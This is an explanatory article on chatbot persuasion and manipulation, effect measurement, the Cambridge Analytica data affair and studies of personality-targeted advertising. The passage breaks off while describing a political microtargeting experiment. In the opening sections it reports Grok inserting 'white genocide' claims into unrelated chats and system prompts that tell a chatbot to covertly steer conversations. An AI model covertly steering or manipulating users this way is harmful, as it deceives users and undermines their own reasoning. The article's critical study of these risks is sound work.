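# Persuasion by AI chatbots and the risk of targeted manipulation, with Cambridge Analytica as precedent

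## What persuasion, manipulation and microtargeting mean, and how their effects are measured

AI persuasion is the use of AI-generated text or speech to change what people believe, prefer or do. Much of the research on it concerns chatbots, because a chatbot can answer objections as they come up and one company can run the same chatbot in millions of private conversations at once. Together, these abilities raise the worry that an operator could change a single hidden instruction and have the chatbot argue the same case to every user, adapted to what each one has said, with no public message for others to check.

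In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out that a company could promote a view far less noticeably by having its chatbot favour some sources or arguments over others.

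Chatbots of this kind run on large language models. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes such a model as a neural network trained on large collections of text to generate more text by predicting what comes next. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how the model behaves, including how polite it is, what it refuses and how hard it argues. An operator can also change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining it by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Companies rarely disclose their system prompts. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing them, gives examples of instructions that work against the user, including one to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking".

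### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. It includes giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, would use the term only for this. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them, hiding the influencer's aims, or exploiting a weakness.

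An invented case shows where this gets difficult. A town is about to vote on building a tram line, and a resident asks a chatbot about it. All of the following end with the chatbot recommending a yes vote:

- The chatbot sets out costs, journey times and traffic, including the figures that count against the tram, and explains why it still comes down in favour.
- Everything the chatbot says is true, but it leaves out that the tram will raise local taxes for ten years.
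- The chatbot says that the national government will pay for everything, which is false.
- The chatbot gives a fair account of the costs and benefits, but the firm that hopes to build the line has paid for the recommendation, and the resident has no way of finding out.

Giving the full figures is persuasion on anyone's account, and the lie about who pays is manipulation on nearly anyone's. The missing tax rise is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which its publisher revised in 2026, notes that even purely accurate information might manipulate through the choice of what to include. As for the paid recommendation, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) puts the weight on exactly this feature: a system covertly pursues an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Someone who cares mainly about the quality of the reasons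 could answer that the resident got good ones, and that the firm's offence is a failure to disclose. (That seems a bit too generous to the firm. The resident would probably have checked the figures more carefully had they known who was paying.)

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition that sorts all such cases. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits the paid recommendation well. But nagging and guilt trips are not hidden, and most people call them manipulative. A chatbot that kept telling a lonely user how let down it would feel if they voted no would be doing this openly. Other philosophers define manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief, an unwarranted fear or a misplaced focus of attention. This definition covers the lie and probably the missing tax rise, but it does not easily cover nagging either. Definitions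 based on pressure cover nagging but not the lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill advises that, for practical purposes, people worry less about the word, identify the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint, and ask whether that feature is a problem.

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, and AI makes the dispute worse. If a developer trains a chatbot to get as many sign-ups as possible, the training may favour replies that make people feel guilty, because guilt works, even though nobody chose that tactic. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found no consensus on whether manipulation needs an intention to manipulate. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that the trickery account fits badly when the effect comes from the system itself, which most people think has no intentions.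 One could say that the guilt-inducing chatbot does not manipulate, or that manipulation never required intent. Michael Klenk takes a position between these, treating manipulation as a kind of negligence in which someone influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. On that view, a careless developer could be accused of manipulation.

AI researchers also define these terms differently, which matters when comparing their results. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat manipulation and rational persuasion as kinds of persuasion. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which works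 without the target's full awareness, with honest argument that leaves people authentically endorsing their new belief. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so an honest argument that works would count as a risk.

A questionnaire can show that a person's opinion changed, but not whether facts or fear changed it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures changes in people's beliefs and behaviour separately from manipulative cues in what the model wrote, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. It calls the changes "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have contributed to them.

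### Microtargeting and personalisation

Microtargeting means using data about a person or small group to choose which message they receive. The ICO's *Microtargeting*, a guidance page from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of someone who researches a new car and then starts to see advertisements from car makers and car insurers. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which offered campaigns messages matched to personality, made political microtargeting notorious. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), on political advertising, distinguishes choosing whom to address or exclude from the automated optimisation that platforms use to spread an advertisement. This optimisation can have effects that the sponsor never intended.

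AI researchers use "personalisation" to mean giving an AI system information about a person so that it can tailor its messages to them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this in its simplest form by adding each participant's starting opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's prompt. An advertiser needs data on a voter before sending anything, but a chatbot can begin with none and adjust to what the person types. El-Sayed and colleagues count this ability to adjust among the reasons that conversation carries a new kind of risk.

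Neither practice is manipulation by definition. Telling a bus commuter how the tram will change the bus routes is targeted, but the information is relevant to the commuter. Picking out anxious residents to frighten them about crime on trams, however, is manipulative.

### How to read an effect

Suppose researchers in the tram town recruit 1,000 residents and split them at random into two groups of 500. One group talks for ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for the tram. The control group talks with the same chatbot about cooking. Everyone then rates their support for the tram from 0 to 100.

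Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything but the conversation. If the researchers had instead compared people who chose to discuss the tram with people who didn't, they would mostly have measured who was already interested in trams. The control group also accounts for outside events, since news of a tram crash that morning would affect both groups. Uneven dropout can make the groups differ again. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers therefore reran their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their old opinion, and the main results held.

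Say the control group averages 50 and the tram group 56. The persuasive effect is the difference, 6 points.

Not every study uses a 0–100 scale, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. If the residents' answers have an SD of 30 points, the effect is 6/30 = 0.2 SD. In a town where people already mostly agreed with each other, with an SD of 15, the same six-point effect would be 0.4 SD, so a large effect in SDs can reflect either a big shift or a narrow spread.

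Another random split of the same people would have given a slightly different estimate, and the confidence interval indicates how different. The standard error here is 30 × √(1/500 + 1/500), about 1.9 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 2.3 to 9.7. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that if researchers repeatedly computed such intervals in valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it, though a review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that a high proportion of people overstate that certainty. An effect can also be unimportant even if its interval excludes zero. With 50,000 residents in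 each group, an effect of half a point would be very small but statistically significant, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

The average change in support does not show how many votes changed. Assume that residents vote yes if their support is above 50. If one resident in five moves from 10 to 40 and nobody else moves, average support rises by six points and no vote changes. If one in five instead moves from 40 to 70, the average also rises by six points, but the yes side gains 20 percentage points. If everybody moves up by six points, only those who were at or just below 50 switch to yes.

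Studies use "percentage points" to mean different things. Hackenburg and colleagues mean points on a scale of agreement, averaged over people, while Velez and colleagues mean a share of people. Velez and colleagues had participants discuss universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with a chatbot that openly argued against each participant's view. One conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (95% interval 0.31 to 0.41), or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Treating one survey question as a hypothetical ballot, they put the same effect at 21 percentage points of the vote (16.9 to 24.9). That figure depends on counting neutral answers as votes against, so a participant who moved from neutral to mild support was counted as switching their vote.

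Akbulut and colleagues use odds ratios instead. If 40% of the control group and 50% of the tram group end up in favour, the odds are 40 to 60 and 50 to 50, and the odds ratio is 1.5, although support has grown by only a quarter. Unlike most control groups, theirs read cards that already leaned to one side, so the ratio measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of reading slanted text. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly compare with no persuasive conversation, which should give a larger effect for the same chatbot.

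### What each kind of study can show

The tram study is a survey experiment, in which researchers recruit people, usually pay them, and have them read or discuss something before answering questions. Such experiments provide good evidence that the conversation caused the change, and they let researchers vary one ingredient at a time, such as the prompt or the model. They can't show how often people would have such conversations on their own. Experiments could overstate chatbots' everyday influence for this reason, but they could also understate it. As Velez and colleagues note, participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas someone's everyday assistant may have earned their trust and could return to a subject for weeks.

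In a field experiment, researchers still assign people at random, but measure the effect during people's ordinary activity. The result therefore also depends on exposure, meaning whether and how often a persuasive message reaches a person. Suppose the tram chatbot becomes the everyday assistant of 10,000 residents, and one in twenty ever brings up the tram. Even if each of those conversations has the same 6-point effect as in the survey experiment, the average effect across all residents is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 points, or 0.01 SD. Such differences in exposure are one reason field results can be about a tenth of survey results, even when the chatbot is equally persuasive.

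Field experiments also have limitations. Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, told them that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, and tested only one policy, basic income. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so the result may not apply to abortion or a presidential race.

Case reports, such as those on the Grok episode, come from journalists, companies, courts and regulators, and describe what a particular operator did. They can establish that a chatbot pushed a claim into unrelated conversations, and sometimes who was responsible, but without a comparison group they can't show whether anyone came to believe it. They also can't show that a campaign won because it bought a targeting tool, since it might have won anyway. Case reports are still often the only evidence of what operators have done with real budgets and personal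 data. Investigators with legal powers can also search servers and compel witnesses, which experimenters can't do.

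## What Cambridge Analytica did, according to the investigations

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that sold voter profiles and targeted advertising, mainly in the United States. *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023), a case study of its methods for defence planners, dates its operations to 2013–2018 and describes it as part of a larger group, Strategic Communications Laboratories (SCL). The group's companies shared staff, and Alexander Nix ran both Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections, the British company that signed the most important contract. According to *Collusion Reading Diary*, a summary of a US Senate inquiry by the legal site Lawfare, the conservative hedge fund owner Robert Mercer provided the first $15 million and took 90% of the company. Steve Bannon, who later helped run Donald Trump's campaign, became its vice president.

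Most of the reliable evidence comes from three official bodies. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating the use of data in politics in 2017. In February 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, gave the ICO evidence about an app that had collected Facebook data on tens of millions of people, and in March ICO officers searched the company's premises. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) is an interim account. The ICO (2020) gave its conclusions in a letter to Parliament after reviewing 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the company, and the Senate Intelligence Committee examined it in an inquiry into Russian interference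 in the 2016 election.

None of the investigations had all the evidence. Several senior figures refused to speak to the ICO, and some of the devices it seized were damaged or encrypted. The Senate committee could not question Nix or obtain the company's internal correspondence. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy and never answered the FTC's complaint, so, as Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips explains in *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC treated the allegations as undisputed. But the ICO reached much the same account of the data collection from seized material and interviews, so there is little reason to doubt the main facts.

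### From a personality quiz to 30 million voter profiles

The method came from psychologists at Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre. Their Facebook quiz scored people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the "OCEAN" traits), and they compared the scores with the pages those people had "liked". For example, people who liked George W. Bush, hip-hop and a certain romantic comedy tended to have a conventional and conservative personality. According to the ICO, the researchers claimed that as few as 68 likes were enough to predict many characteristics accurately, including ethnicity and political affiliation.

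SCL wanted to use this research for American campaigns. Academics at the Centre turned down the terms, but Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the same university, was willing. Kogan also had a Facebook app that could collect data about its users' friends, which SCL could not easily get elsewhere. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose this access, though existing apps kept it for another year. In May Kogan asked Facebook for access beyond the deadline, for research. Facebook refused, but the app kept running.

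Later that month Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with SCL Elections on 4 June 2014. GSR would collect Facebook data in 11 US states, predict people's personalities, match the results to voter records that SCL supplied, and send the matched data back. SCL and Cambridge Analytica paid all the costs, which Phillips puts at over $500,000. They also revised the app's terms of use and added survey questions about national security, which interested one of their clients.

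A survey company recruited Americans to take the quiz for a few dollars each. About half of them at first refused to let the app into their Facebook accounts. The app then began to display a promise that it would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But it collected each quiz taker's Facebook user ID, which leads directly to their profile, along with their gender, birth date, city, likes and list of friends. It also collected the names, birth dates, cities and likes of those friends, without anyone asking them. Facebook allowed this unless the friends had changed their default settings.

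The totals in different accounts vary because they count different people:

- About 300,000 people worldwide used the app. The FTC (2019) puts the number in the US at 250,000 to 270,000.
- Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide, nearly all of them friends of the people who took the quiz.
- The data that GSR passed to SCL eventually covered about 30 million registered US voters.

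Kogan used the quiz-takers' answers to train a program to predict personality from likes alone, then applied it to their friends. For example, a friend who had never seen the quiz but had liked a church, a country singer and a hunting magazine would get scores based on how quiz-takers with similar likes tended to describe themselves. At most 270,000 of the 30 million people took the quiz, so about 99% of the personality profiles must have been predictions of this kind, with no answers from the person to check them against. Kogan gave each score a confidence level and generally wanted at least ten likes before trusting it. This is far fewer than the Centre's 68, though the two figures are for somewhat different tasks.

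Next, the partners matched the Facebook profiles to SCL's voter files by name, date of birth and location. The scores would have been nearly useless to a campaign without this step, so they first tested it in a small trial. Maria's record would then include her predicted personality, her address, her age, how often she votes and how likely she is to be a Republican. GSR delivered data on about 2.1 million voters in autumn 2014. A second agreement, in January 2015, added the other 39 states, though with a more limited set of personality scores. In April SCL also obtained the data Kogan had used to train the program, and a record of who had liked any of about 500 pages SCL had picked.

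SCL then used these records to make further predictions about everyone in its database, including their partisanship and their views on subjects such as gay rights, the Bible and the National Rifle Association. It used these predictions to find groups of similar people to whom a campaign could advertise. Maria might have been placed in a group of churchgoing gun owners and shown the same advertisement as the rest of them, rather than one written for her alone.

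The partners could not agree on further work, and their collaboration ended in May 2015. That December, after press reports about the data, Facebook demanded that they delete it, and both Kogan and SCL certified that they had. According to the ICO, SCL's staff searched for the data in early 2016 so that they could delete it. They were still deleting more, including a database called "kogan_import", in April 2017, around the time Nix signed a certificate saying that all of it was gone. The ICO also found data that appeared to come from GSR and SCL in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, and evidence that people had shared data with two universities and with Wylie's own company, Eunoia Technologies. It could not always tell whether a file came from Kogan's app. The FTC's *Complaint* (2019) alleges that other people or companies still held the data, or models built from it, more than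 three years after Facebook's demand.

### What the company claimed and what the ICO found

SCL's marketing material claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO concluded that this may have been an exaggeration. It did not have a complete list of the company's data, but it found evidence of what the company held in September 2015. The main entries were:

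| Data | People covered | Data points per person |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | 160 million | about 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | about 500 |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook likes | 30 million | 570 |
| Psychographic inventories | 30 million | 10 |

Someone who appeared in every row would have had about 4,130 data points, and most people would have had far fewer. The rows add up to roughly 400 billion data points across everyone, whereas the marketing claim implies 1.15 trillion. The ICO also quotes an estimate of over 130 billion for the data that the company bought. Only 10 of the 4,130 data points were psychographic, the kind for which the company became famous. Many of the 570 Facebook entries may have carried little information, since a record that Maria had *not* liked a page would presumably count as a data point.

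The company's methods were mostly standard. Its analysts downloaded free, widely used software libraries, tried several kinds of model and looked for the combination that predicted best on a given dataset. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this. That undermines any claim that the company had secret technology, but it does not show that its predictions were bad. Data scientists routinely build good models with the same libraries, and a rival campaign with the same data could have done so too.

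Accuracy is a more serious problem. The models had some success predicting the attributes of people whose data was used to train them, but the ICO thought that accuracy was "likely much lower" for anyone else. A model can pick up coincidences among the people it learns from, such as a few anxious quiz-takers who happen to like the same band, that do not hold for other people. The ICO did not publish an accuracy figure, so its conclusion is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

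Even a fairly good prediction would produce many mistakes. Suppose a model could correctly judge whether someone is more or less anxious than average 70% of the time (an invented figure). If its mistakes were evenly balanced, 30% of the people it labelled "anxious" would be less anxious than average and would receive an advertisement designed for somebody else. That might still be better than sending the advertisement to everyone, but it falls well short of knowing each voter's personality.

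The ICO found internal messages in which some of the company's staff doubted the accuracy of its processing and worried about the gap between what it told outsiders and what it was doing. These messages probably deserve more weight than most of what people said after the scandal, because their writers were not trying to impress a client or defend themselves to a regulator.

### Which campaigns used the data

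Cambridge Analytica worked for Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination and then for Donald Trump's campaign. It is much less clear whether either campaign used the Facebook data.

In its 2018 update, the ICO stated that SCL had used some of the data to target voters in the 2016 presidential election. By 2020 it only suspected that the election work had drawn on the data, though it understood that SCL had placed Facebook advertisements informed by the profiling. It could not determine from the digital evidence whether any specific part of a campaign had used specific data from GSR. Settling this would take something like the audience list for a particular advertisement and proof that Kogan's scores had helped to produce that list.

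Witnesses contradict each other about how the campaigns used the company's work. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign, told the Senate committee that he had accepted help with data but declined the "psychographic profiling". NPR's Scott Detrow reported that people in both campaigns denied using the Facebook data, and that both campaigns grew dissatisfied with the company. The company also denied using the data for Trump, although some former employees disputed this, according to iNFOnews' *Cambridge Analytica ex-boss banned from running companies*. The Senate committee noticed that witnesses from Trump's campaign consistently played down the company's role. Lawfare recounts that the committee obtained documents suggesting that the campaign "may have leveraged" the psychographic work. This evidence casts doubt on Parscale's account but does not refute it.

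The Trump campaign's decision to hire the company is weak evidence that its product worked. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, told the committee that the campaign had hired the company to secure the support of the Mercer family, who were pressing the campaign to do so.

The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica played no part in the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union, as had originally been suspected in Britain, beyond some early enquiries that involved analysing membership data from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave. Kogan's data could not have helped the campaign, because the data SCL received was about American voters. In 2014 SCL and GSR had apparently intended to target British voters in the same way, but they did not go ahead.

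AggregateIQ, a Canadian company, attracted some of the suspicion because it built software and placed advertisements for SCL and also worked for Vote Leave, a pro-Brexit campaign. The ICO found evidence of a very close relationship between AggregateIQ and SCL, which AggregateIQ denied. For the referendum, however, AggregateIQ used Vote Leave's own data and Facebook's standard tools, including one that finds users similar to those on a list. The ICO found no further evidence of Russian involvement on SCL's servers.

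Another accusation is that the company helped to discourage people from voting. In September 2020 Channel 4 News, a British television programme, reported that it had obtained the voter database behind Trump's 2016 campaign, and that the campaign had placed 3.5 million Black Americans in a category labelled "Deterrence", for people it hoped would stay at home. According to CBS News' *Christopher Wylie*, Wylie told US senators that people at the company had discussed voter suppression and targeting African-American voters. But he also testified that Trump's campaign had not been a client during his time there. The "Deterrence" label is evidence that the campaign wanted these people not to vote, but it does not establish which advertisements they saw, whether the Facebook data played a part in choosing them, or whether anyone stayed at home as a result.

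### Penalties

Facebook received much larger fines than Cambridge Analytica did. In the UK it paid £500,000 in November 2019, after settling an appeal, over transparency and security failings that had let the app collect the data. SCL Elections was fined £18,000, and only for a related offence. David Carroll, an American professor, asked the company in 2017 for all the data it held on him. The company first denied that he had any right to it, then ignored an ICO order to comply, and the ICO prosecuted. The ICO added that the company's poor data practices would probably have led to further action if it had tried to continue trading.

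Nix accepted a seven-year ban from serving as a company director in the UK. According to LBC's *Ex-Cambridge Analytica boss banned from being a company director*, he did not dispute that he had caused or allowed SCL Elections or related companies to market "potentially unethical services". The Insolvency Service, the government agency that sought the ban, gave bribery stings, honey traps and "voter disengagement campaigns" as examples. The ban was for marketing these services, not for the use of Facebook data. It confirms that the companies offered to discourage people from voting, but not that they did so for any client.

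In the US, the FTC ruled unanimously in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people by promising not to collect identifiable information. It also found that the company had falsely claimed to follow an agreement on transfers of personal data from the EU. The FTC's final order required the company to delete what it had collected through the app and forbade it to misrepresent how it protects personal information. The order could not change much in practice, because the company had already collapsed. Kogan and Nix settled separately and had to destroy the data and any work derived from it, including algorithms. The FTC later made those settlements final, according to Benton Institute's *FTC Grants Final Approval to Settlement with Former Cambridge Analytica CEO*.

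Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order, in a case that covered much more than Kogan's app. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had shared people's data with apps their friends used, even when those people had chosen the most restrictive sharing settings, and that it had collected phone numbers for security and then used them for advertising. Facebook paid another $100 million to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors. BusinessLIVE's *Facebook to pay $100m fine over Cambridge Analytica’s misuse of users’ data* (2019) reports that the commission alleged Facebook had described misuse of data as a hypothetical risk when it knew that misuse had already happened. Facebook neither admitted nor denied this allegation.

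### A serious breach and an oversold product

The affair can be seen as a serious breach of consent and security. Half of the quiz-takers refused to share their Facebook data until the app gave them false information, so consent mattered to them. Their friends never had a chance to refuse. Facebook let many apps, including Kogan's, collect friends' data at the time, but its rules did not allow apps to use this data commercially, and its permission did not amount to the friends' consent. Keeping copies of the data in personal email accounts made the breach worse. All of this would be just as wrong if the data had influenced no votes.

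Others think the company mainly sold a conventional product with extraordinary marketing. Kogan told British MPs that his work for SCL was worthless and that Trump's campaign was unlikely to have used the data, according to Verdict. IAPP's *At U.S. Senate hearing, Cambridge Analytica whistleblower takes center stage* reports that the political scientist Eitan Hersh told the US Senate he did not believe the data would have been effective in swaying voters. Kogan had good reason to call his own work useless, since he was accused of helping to swing an election. Nix had the opposite incentive, and claimed credit for the successes of both Cruz and Trump. The company's own staff also had doubts, which are harder to dismiss as self-interested.

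These views are compatible. The evidence supports the first very strongly and the second fairly well. The evidence for the second is weaker because the investigators were mostly looking for something else. The ICO studied how the company handled personal data, and the Senate committee "did not examine the effectiveness" of its work. Searching more servers would probably not have shown whether the advertisements worked, because nobody had withheld them from a randomly chosen group of voters for comparison. Experiments on personality-matched advertising can make that comparison, but not for the 2016 election.

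## Whether advertising matched to personality or group works

Cambridge Analytica's pitch depended on the claims that Facebook likes reveal someone's personality and that people respond better to advertisements that suit their personality. The first claim has good support, at least for people with many likes. The best-known evidence for the second comes from advertisements for consumer products, where the gain is smaller than the published percentages suggest.

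### Predicting personality from likes

Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell did much of the early work at Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre, whose methods SCL wanted to use. In 2013 they and Thore Graepel showed that likes predict personality and other private traits, and in 2015 they and Wu Youyou compared such predictions with judgements by people who knew the person. *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica* (Andrews, 2018) reports that 10 likes were enough to judge someone's traits more accurately than their coworkers could, and 70 were enough to beat their close friends. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* reports that an algorithm with 300 likes can do better than a spouse.

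"Accurately" here means close to the person's own answers on a personality questionnaire, so any flattering answers people give about themselves carry over into the predictions. Coworkers may also be easy to beat, since they often have little idea how anxious or imaginative someone is at home. Kogan generally wanted at least ten likes before trusting a score, so his scores for some voters would have been about as accurate as a coworker's judgment.

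What a like indicates about someone's personality can also change over time. Liking *Game of Thrones* might have been a good sign of introversion when the series began in 2011, but less so once the show became widely popular. A campaign using an old model could therefore send advertisements to the wrong people without knowing it.

### Three Facebook campaigns

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested the second claim with three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers target people by their likes but not by their personality. The researchers therefore used a database of likes and personality questionnaire scores to calculate the average personality of the people who had liked each page, and picked pages with extreme averages. The list for introverts included "Stargate"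 and "Computers", and the list for extraverts included "Making People Laugh". The researchers could then show an advertisement to anyone linked to at least one page on a list.

A single like is a crude measure of personality. People who liked the extraverted pages scored on average 0.54 SD above the mean for extraversion, and people who liked the introverted pages only 0.20 SD below it. If scores within each group follow a bell curve as wide as the whole population's, about 71% of the "extraverts" were more extraverted than average, and about 58% of the "introverts" were less extraverted than average. Matz and colleagues argue that their results are a conservative estimate, because a company with someone's full history of likes could profile them better.

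The largest campaign sold cosmetics to British women aged 18 to 40. One advertisement for extraverts showed a woman dancing, with the slogan "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)". One for introverts showed a woman looking in a mirror, with the words "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Extraverted and introverted women each received both kinds. Another campaign promoted a crossword app to Americans with high or low openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. Its advertising used the phrase "unleash your creativity" for open people and "settle in with an all-time favorite" for conventional people.

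| Audience and product | Matching advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, cosmetics | 121 purchases from 762,197 people (15.9 per 100,000) | 62 from 762,218 (8.1) |
| Extraverts, cosmetics | 117 purchases from 814,308 people (14.4 per 100,000) | 90 from 791,270 (11.4) |
| Low openness, crossword app | 174 installs from 18,210 people (956 per 100,000) | 37 from 8,926 (415) |
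| High openness, crossword app | 140 installs from 29,277 people (478 per 100,000) | 149 from 27,763 (537) |

Across both audiences, people who saw matching cosmetics advertisements were 1.54 times as likely to buy (95% interval 1.25 to 1.90) but no more likely to click. For the crossword app, matching raised clicks by a factor of 1.38 and installs by 1.31. The often repeated figures of "40% more clicks" and "50% more purchases" come from these results.

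The effect was small in absolute terms. The cosmetics campaign reached 3.1 million women and produced 390 purchases. Matching raised sales from about 9.8 to 15.1 per 100,000 women, or one extra purchase for roughly every 19,000 women reached, which is far from knowing what would persuade each person. Matching can still be good business. Among introverts, the advertising cost of each purchase was £7.80 with the matching advertisements and £15.93 with the mismatched ones.

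The last campaign promoted a bubble-shooting game to women who already played similar games and whose likes suggested they were fairly introverted. Matz and colleagues compared the company's usual text, "Ready? FIRE!", with a gentler one that began "Phew! Hard day?". The gentle text produced 784 installs from 209,480 people (0.37%), against 1,053 from 324,770 (0.32%) for the usual one. This campaign had no extraverted audience, so the gentle text might have worked better for everybody, though Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that this is not the whole explanation.

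Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, object that these campaigns cannot show that matching caused the extra sales, because individual women were not randomly assigned to advertisements. The researchers chose the audience, and Facebook's software then selected who in it saw each advertisement, partly by predicting who would respond.

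Suppose the introverted audience consists of students and office workers, and students buy more cosmetics. If the software shows the mirror advertisement mostly to students and the dancing one mostly to office workers, the mirror advertisement will sell more even if the slogans make no difference. Facebook's own tool for comparing advertisements would not have solved this. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (Braun, 2024) explains that the platform still picks different people for different advertisements in such comparisons, so researchers can't separate the effect of the message from that of the audience.

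In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agree that delivery algorithms can distort field studies, but think this is unlikely to explain their results. Their doubt is reasonable, because if the algorithm had just been good at finding customers for the mirror advertisement, that advertisement would have sold better in both audiences. To produce the cosmetics result without any effect of matching, the algorithm would have had to find better customers for the mirror advertisement among introverts and for the dancing one among extraverts. The result also held after the researchers adjusted for age.

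However, delivery was clearly uneven. In the low-openness audience, the matching crossword advertisement reached twice as many people as the mismatched one. The objection probably casts more doubt on the exact figure of 1.54 than on the idea that matching helped some people.

### When targeting pays

Another problem with the 1.54 is that it comes from comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones, which no sensible advertiser would deliberately send. The realistic alternative to targeting is to send everyone the single message that works best.

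Imagine that the tram campaign has two messages, and that half the town commutes by bus and half drives. Message A raises support by 4 points among commuters and 2 points among drivers. Message B raises it by 1 point among commuters and 3 among drivers. The campaign has these options:

- Sending A to everyone yields (4 + 2)/2 = 3.0 points.
- Sending B to everyone yields (1 + 3)/2 = 2.0 points.
- Sending A to every commuter and B to every driver yields (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 points.

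Now suppose the campaign has to guess who drives, and is right 70% of the time in both groups. Commuters move by 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 points on average, and drivers by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. The overall average is 2.9 points, slightly less than the 3 points the campaign would get by sending everyone A.

Targeting with accuracy *p* yields 1.5 + 2*p* points, which equals 3.0 when *p* is 75%. Sending B rather than A to a driver gains 1 point, but sending it to a commuter by mistake loses 3, so the campaign has to be right three times for every mistake to do as well as sending everyone A.

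The break-even accuracy depends on how differently people respond. If B moved drivers by 5 points instead of 3, either message sent to everyone would yield 3.0 points, and targeting would beat both if more than half the guesses were right. At 70% accuracy, targeting would yield 3.6 points.

A careful campaign could also use B only where it was confident. Suppose it can identify a tenth of the town as drivers with 90% certainty. B would move those people by 2.8 points and A by 2.2, so switching them to B would gain 0.6 points among them, or 0.06 points across the town. Kogan's confidence levels would have allowed SCL to do this. The gain is real, but it might not justify the price of the data.

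Matz and colleagues' counts allow the same comparison. If introverts and extraverts are weighted equally, sending everyone the introverted cosmetics advertisements would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, while matching advertisements to personality produced about 15.1. The gain is 11%, compared with the headline figure of 54%. The 11% gain comes from the difference between 117 and 90 purchases among extraverts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

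The gain from matching disappears for the crossword app. The "all-time favorite" advertisement did much better among conventional people and slightly better among open people, though the second difference could easily be chance. Sending it to everyone would therefore have done at least as well as matching. These recalculations are still affected by the uneven delivery, and they use the results to pick the best advertisement, which the researchers could not have known beforehand. But an advertiser could have found out by testing both, without profiling anybody.

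### Political advertisements

MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes a survey experiment in which Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues made this more realistic comparison for politics. In 2022 they showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements about it. The policies were the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. They used the answers to train a model to predict which video would work best on whom. Then they recruited over 5,000 more people. Some saw the video the model picked for them, others saw the video that had worked best overall, and others saw a random one.

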